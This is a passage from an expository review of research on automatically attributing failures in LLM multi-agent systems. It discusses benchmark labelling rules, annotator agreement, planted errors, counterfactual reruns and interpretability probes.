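Newer general-purpose models also do well without a special method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as naming the step that caused the failure from the transcript alone. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of hand-crafted ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 11 of 28 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

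### What makes a failure hard to trace

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reference answer helps. They collected 220 new failures and recorded each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With the reference answer, their best method had a step accuracy of 32.9% for CaptainAgent's teams and 33.0% for Magentic-One. Without the answer, the figures were 25.9% and 27.5%. Agent accuracy fell from about 68% to about 61% for both.

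Hiding the agents' inputs and the description of the system had a larger effect, cutting the step accuracy of a similar method from 30% to 17%. Who&When's transcripts mostly lack this information, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judge that at least 21% of its failures can't be attributed reliably from the transcripts. The missing information makes attribution harder for human labelers as well as for models.

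Failures are generally harder to trace in long transcripts. In Magentic-One failures that researchers had caused deliberately, Guo and colleagues found the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% of longer runs. The pattern is less clear for natural failures. Liao and colleagues divided the hand-crafted runs into six groups by length, from 5–16 steps up to 113–130. Their step accuracy did not fall much as runs got longer, although agent accuracy fell in some of the longer groups. Each group had only 9 to 11 runs, so one run changes a group's accuracy by about ten points.

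The position of the error may matter more than the length of the transcript. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, step accuracy with the reference answer was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when another agent's search fails.

### How far the annotators agree

Accuracy here means agreement with labels, most of which are ratings by people who read a transcript. Before discussion, the three annotators in Chen, Wang and colleagues' study had an agreement of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels are unanimous because the procedure required it.

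Annotators can agree much better on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports an agreement of 0.929 for sorting failures on software tasks by type of cause, including defects in the task itself. Agreeing that a task was faulty is probably easier than agreeing on which of 30 steps went wrong.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that allows a failure to have several defensible causes. Three hired experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert blames a step, a second expert also blames it only about 48% of the time.

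Some of these disagreements are about the right way to do the task. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. Only the first analyst would call the early coding step a mistake.

Therefore, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them. They run a model three times, rank the steps by how often it marks them, and score how well the two rankings match, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted teams and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

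One paper concludes that models looked bad at naming the agent that caused a failure mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. The evidence for this is incomplete, because a ranking score gives partial credit and isn't comparable with accuracy. Scoring each of the three experts against the other two would show how close the models are to human performance.

### One label for two causes

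In the customer-list example, correcting step 5 would also have saved the run, if a proper test had led the coder to fix the program. Different benchmarks would label this failure differently:

| What the label should name | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction would have saved the run (Who&When) | Step 2, coder |
| The point where failure became unavoidable, given that checkers are supposed to catch errors (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Step 5, checker |
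| Every step that contributed (In and colleagues) | Steps 2 and 5 |

*AgentRx* (2026) similarly sets the task of finding the first critical failure from which the system can't recover. A method that does well under one of these rules may do badly under another, even if it is no worse at diagnosing failures. Always choosing the earliest step also makes coders look worse than checkers, while Chen, Wang and colleagues' rule makes checkers look worse.

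When a failure has more than one defensible cause, forcing a single label on it limits the accuracy that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose half the failures in a benchmark have two equally defensible causes, and the annotators picked between them more or less at random. A judge that can identify every cause but name only one step per failure would score 75%. It could do better only by learning which causes the annotators tend to pick.

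Sometimes no step qualifies as decisive. Suppose the planner had also left out one of the two lists. Correcting either mistake alone would still leave a faulty program, so neither is decisive under the usual definition. *ASCon* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of error.

Omissions cause a similar problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined customer-service tasks in which a computer can check whether the correct actions would still lead to success. Only 39 of 257 failures contained an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent never did what it should have done.

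Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 Magentic-One runs in which a content filter blocked a request and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The published labels attribute the failure to the orchestrator in 4 of these runs and to another agent in 21. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), people traced 56 of 102 failures to the software that carries a model's instructions to its tools, but an AI judge that read the transcripts attributed 97 of the 102 to the model.

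### A rater model for annotators

In and colleagues' data suit a rater model well, because the same three experts went through every run. The simplest Rasch model would be

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = bᵢ − cⱼ

where P is the probability that expert j marks step i, bᵢ is how clearly the step went wrong, and cⱼ is the expert's reluctance to mark steps. From the average lengths of the runs, each expert judged about 6,500 steps, so the model could estimate their reluctance far more precisely than it could estimate the severity of a student who rates three teammates.

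However, the correction wouldn't change the order of the steps. When every expert judges everything, the model ranks steps only by how many experts marked each one, as In and colleagues already do. The model would be more useful in a larger project where each annotator labels only some of the runs.

Like other rater models, this one assumes that everyone judges the same quality, so it would count the disagreement about starting with code as noise. Labels within a run may also depend on one another, because an expert who finds one convincing cause may stop looking for others.

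When annotators must choose exactly one step, as in Who&When, a model can't estimate how severe each annotator is. The same is true when students divide a fixed number of points. A model could still estimate each annotator's preference for early steps or certain roles if the benchmark included the labels annotators chose before their discussion.

### Planting errors

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made this way. For each one, its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserted one error, and let the agents continue. They kept only the cases in which the outcome changed from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026).

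The position of a planted error is known for certain. If a run that had succeeded fails once the error is planted, that is good evidence that the error caused the failure, unless unchanged repeats of the run often fail too. But keeping only the runs that fail leaves out mistakes that agents notice and correct. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which plants errors in document-search systems, reports recovery separately because a run that recovers has no failure to attribute.

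Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of planted Magentic-One failures but in only 31.0% of natural ones. The planted runs may be shorter or simpler, which could explain some of the gap. Planting an error can also leave clues. In 636 of the 811 planted Magentic-One runs, a field in the log revealed the altered step, so Guo and colleagues removed it before testing.

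Clues can also be in the text itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) scored methods on the first step at which they raised an alarm:

| Method | Planted failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks only at word frequencies | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% |

The word counter is the best of these methods on planted failures and by far the worst on natural ones. It has probably learned to recognize this dataset's planted errors, which does not help a developer find the agent that caused a natural failure.

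### Repairing a step and rerunning

The most direct way to test a suspected step is to correct it, rerun everything after it, and see whether the team now succeeds. *AgenTracer* used such reruns, along with planted errors, to label failures automatically and train a model on them. A rerun tests whether a step meets the definition of decisive, whereas an annotator only imagines the result. Many AI methods also skip the rerun. Liao and colleagues use a model's opinion as their final check, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses a judge that reasons from the log.

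A single successful rerun can be luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning without any guidance fixed 6.9% of failures. At that rate, someone who tried ten useless repairs, with one rerun each, would have about a 51% chance that at least one would appear to work. The remedy is to rerun several times both with and without the repair.

A repair can also work only because the corrected message contains the solution to the whole task, in which case the run will succeed wherever the message appears. An effective repair shows that the failure could have been avoided at that step, but the error may have started earlier.

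Rerunning requires restoring the situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a fixed program in place of an AI model. They saved 24 situations and restored each several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position of the random-number generator, and including it removed the differences. The final result was the same in every case, so it is unclear how often this problem would cause a wrong attribution.

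Chen, Wang and colleagues used reruns to check the steps a model had flagged as possible mistakes, looking only at the three steps after each correction. With the reference answer, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Accuracy was still measured against the expert annotators' labels, so the gain shows slightly better agreement with the experts. If a rerun had proved the experts wrong, it would have counted as an error.

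### What goes on inside the models

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models detect the failing step without reporting it. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the step that the annotators chose. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best of three prompting methods had a step accuracy of 14.3% on algorithm-generated runs and 7.1% on hand-crafted ones, while the probes reached 47.6% and 28.6%.

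They also developed *grafting*, which finds the attention heads (components that select which parts of the text to use) that tend to focus on the failing step, and feeds their selection into the heads that produce the answer. Grafting improved step accuracy over the best prompt for all seven models on both parts of Who&When.

Zheng and colleagues describe the gap as one between what models know and what they say. But the probes and grafts learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models didn't. A probe could therefore have learned that annotators tend to blame certain positions or roles. A probe that sees only the position and the agent's name would show how much this explains. Grafting is somewhat better evidence because it uses attention that was already there. The seven models had at most 7 billion parameters, though, and the best large models scored higher with an ordinary prompt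 than any of the probes. The results don't show that those larger models have a similar gap.

### Why blame isn't negative credit

An agent's average contribution is the difference in results between many runs with it and many without it. Blame for a failure depends on whether the agent did what an agent in its role should have done in that one run. The checker in the customer-list example deserves some blame for a poor test. But if the pipeline solves 80 of 100 tasks with the checker and 70 without it, removing the checker after this failure would leave the pipeline solving ten fewer tasks in every hundred.

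An agent may lower the team's success rate without making an identifiable mistake, for example by distracting the coder with accurate but very long messages. An agent that does nothing may avoid all blame and earn no credit.

An agent can cause a failure without deserving blame. Suppose the planner chooses a tool that works 99 times out of 100, and this time the tool fails. A different choice would have saved the run, so a repair test would identify the planner's step as decisive, even though the choice was sensible.

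Rerunning the task can't show what an agent was supposed to do, so someone has to choose a standard of conduct before assigning blame. Guo and colleagues treat each handoff as a kind of contract. An agent breaks it by misreading its source or by accepting a claim it should have verified, while an agent that accurately passes on someone else's mistake has only inherited the error. Under this standard, a coder that follows a bad plan might be blameless, unless its instructions tell it to question the plan.

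Counting how often an agent is blamed, even across many failures, doesn't measure its contribution, because the count leaves out successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite earlier work in which poor verification was also common in successful runs. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' data, the agents that browse the web or edit code account for roughly half of the failures. As with ratings, we can't tell from these counts whether those agents are the weakest or just have the hardest jobs.
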